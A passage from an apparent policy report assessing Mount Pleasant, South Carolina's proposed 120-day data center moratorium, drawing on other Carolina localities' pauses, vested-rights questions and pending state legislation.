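Vested rights can be difficult to determine when a project is only partly built, as in York County. QTS plans nine buildings near Lake Wylie, and only a few were under construction when the council first voted. A council member asked whether the moratorium would affect the campus. Deputy County Attorney Laura Dover called that "a difficult question to answer with specificity," WSOC-TV reported, and the county later said it would exempt projects with vested rights.

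Under the state act, whether a moratorium can stop the remaining buildings depends on what the county approved. If one site-specific plan covers all nine buildings, the right covers them all for as long as it lasts. If the county approved only a general plan for building in phases, its rules may require a separate site-specific approval for each phase. In that case, a moratorium could stop the later buildings. Mount Pleasant has no known project of this kind, but it would face the same question if it approved the first phase of a larger site.

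In Colleton County, opposition centered on a site near the ACE Basin, a large area of protected wetlands. *South Carolina county passes first reading on data center moratorium* (DeWitt, Bluffton Today, 2026) reported that two landowners had sued over the project. The council later changed its zoning to allow data centers farther north, but residents were still questioning the proposed site on September 23, according to WTMA's *Colleton County residents raise concerns over proposed data center, power plant projects* (2026). A moratorium can give a county time to change its zoning, but it doesn't by itself settle a dispute over a project already proposed.

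Clarendon County's moratorium also covers battery energy storage systems, which store power for the grid or a large customer. The Sumter Item's *State advocates welcome new data center moratorium in Clarendon* (2026) reports that environmental advocates welcomed the pause but asked the county to close what they called a loophole and be more transparent. Mount Pleasant's reported proposal mentions only data centers, so it presumably would not cover a stand-alone battery site.

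Chesterfield and Newberry counties had enacted moratoriums by July, according to *SC counties are enacting data center moratoriums*, and Greenwood County had started work on a 12-month pause. Newberry's council enacted its moratorium after it voted down the sale of land in a county industrial park to a data center developer.

### Is 120 days enough?

The other councils' experience suggests that 120 days is enough time to write a short set of rules but not a comprehensive one. York County's data center standards had already passed two of three readings when a council committee asked for nine more months. Tega Cay Sun's *York County Planning & Zoning Committee Recommends 9-Month Data Center Moratorium* (2026) lists electricity rates, on-site power generation, noise studies and limits on generators as the unfinished subjects. Dover advised hiring an outside expert if members wanted more detailed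 standards on noise, vibration and heat. Chester County had recently adopted rules on water, noise and setbacks, but its council still wanted six months of further study.

Charlotte is the clearest example of a pause that proved too short. In June 2026 the city council suspended new data center approvals for 150 days, until November 5. The Charlotte Ledger's *Data center pause highlights growth debate* (2026) described such a move as rare, if not unprecedented, for the city. By September 28, day 112 of the pause, the council was preparing to schedule a hearing on an extension. Mount Pleasant's pause would have eight days left on day 112.

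City staff still needed time to review research by the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, and to study how to verify a site's electrical capacity and set cooling standards, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council eyes data center moratorium extension* (2026). On October 26 the council voted unanimously to extend the pause for a year.

Charlotte extended its pause for another year largely because of pending state decisions. WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council votes to extend pause on new data center developments* (2026) reports that council members were waiting for the state legislature to decide how far local governments could regulate data centers, what rules the state would impose and whether to adopt a two-year statewide moratorium. Some council members also raised labor unions' complaints that the pause was keeping union members from getting work.

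North Carolina law also makes the drafting harder. Boone's town attorney told its council that a recent state law prevented the town from removing data centers from its manufacturing district, so it could only add standards for them. South Carolina's planning act lets a council change a district's permitted uses after notice and a hearing. Mount Pleasant could therefore simply remove data centers from a district, which Boone's attorney believed Boone could not do. A council that only wants to restrict data centers to one district and require a special exception has much less to write than Charlotte does.

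Charlotte's experience still suggests that Mount Pleasant should not attempt too much at once. Detailed standards for water, cooling, generators and electrical capacity would probably take more than 120 days to write, especially since town staff would have to finish the first draft in about six weeks. The town would do better to adopt the basic restrictions within the 120 days and add technical standards later.

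The council could also include an option to extend the pause. According to the Municipal Association, some South Carolina ordinances allow a single extension of up to three months by resolution, which takes one vote. With that clause, Mount Pleasant's pause could last about seven months, slightly longer than the six months practitioners presume reasonable but well short of a year. The clause has to be in the original ordinance because, after *Simpkins*, a council cannot safely extend a moratorium by resolution unless an ordinance authorizes it.

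### Bills in the state legislature

A 2026 bill, H. 5286, would have made a local moratorium almost unnecessary. The text published by the South Carolina General Assembly (2026) on February 26 would prohibit the state and every county and town from giving final approval to a new data center before January 1, 2028. The ban would cover rezonings, special exceptions, site plans, building permits and tax incentives. It would apply to facilities whose primary services are storing, managing and processing digital data, a definition that would probably include the 3 MW edge site but not a hospital's server room.

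The bill would take away a council's power to approve a data center, even one that residents wanted. A council could still write zoning rules during the ban, and Mount Pleasant would have far longer than 120 days to do so. No report of the bill's passage has been found. If it had become law in the spring, the counties would have had little reason to adopt their own pauses in the summer and fall.

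The two bills would require a state permit for new data centers. That permit could add a state review to the town's own, or the legislature could let it override local zoning. Carpenter raised the second possibility when telling the Fairfield County council about the effect of statewide regulations that supersede local ordinances.

The legislature's two-year session ended in 2026, so sponsors would have to reintroduce any unpassed bill in the new session that begins in January 2027. If Mount Pleasant's pause began in October, that session would open about a month before the pause expired. The town might then have to finish its rules before it knew whether the state would replace them. Charlotte chose to wait in a similar position, but waiting is riskier for a town whose pause lasts only 120 days, because the old rules then return.
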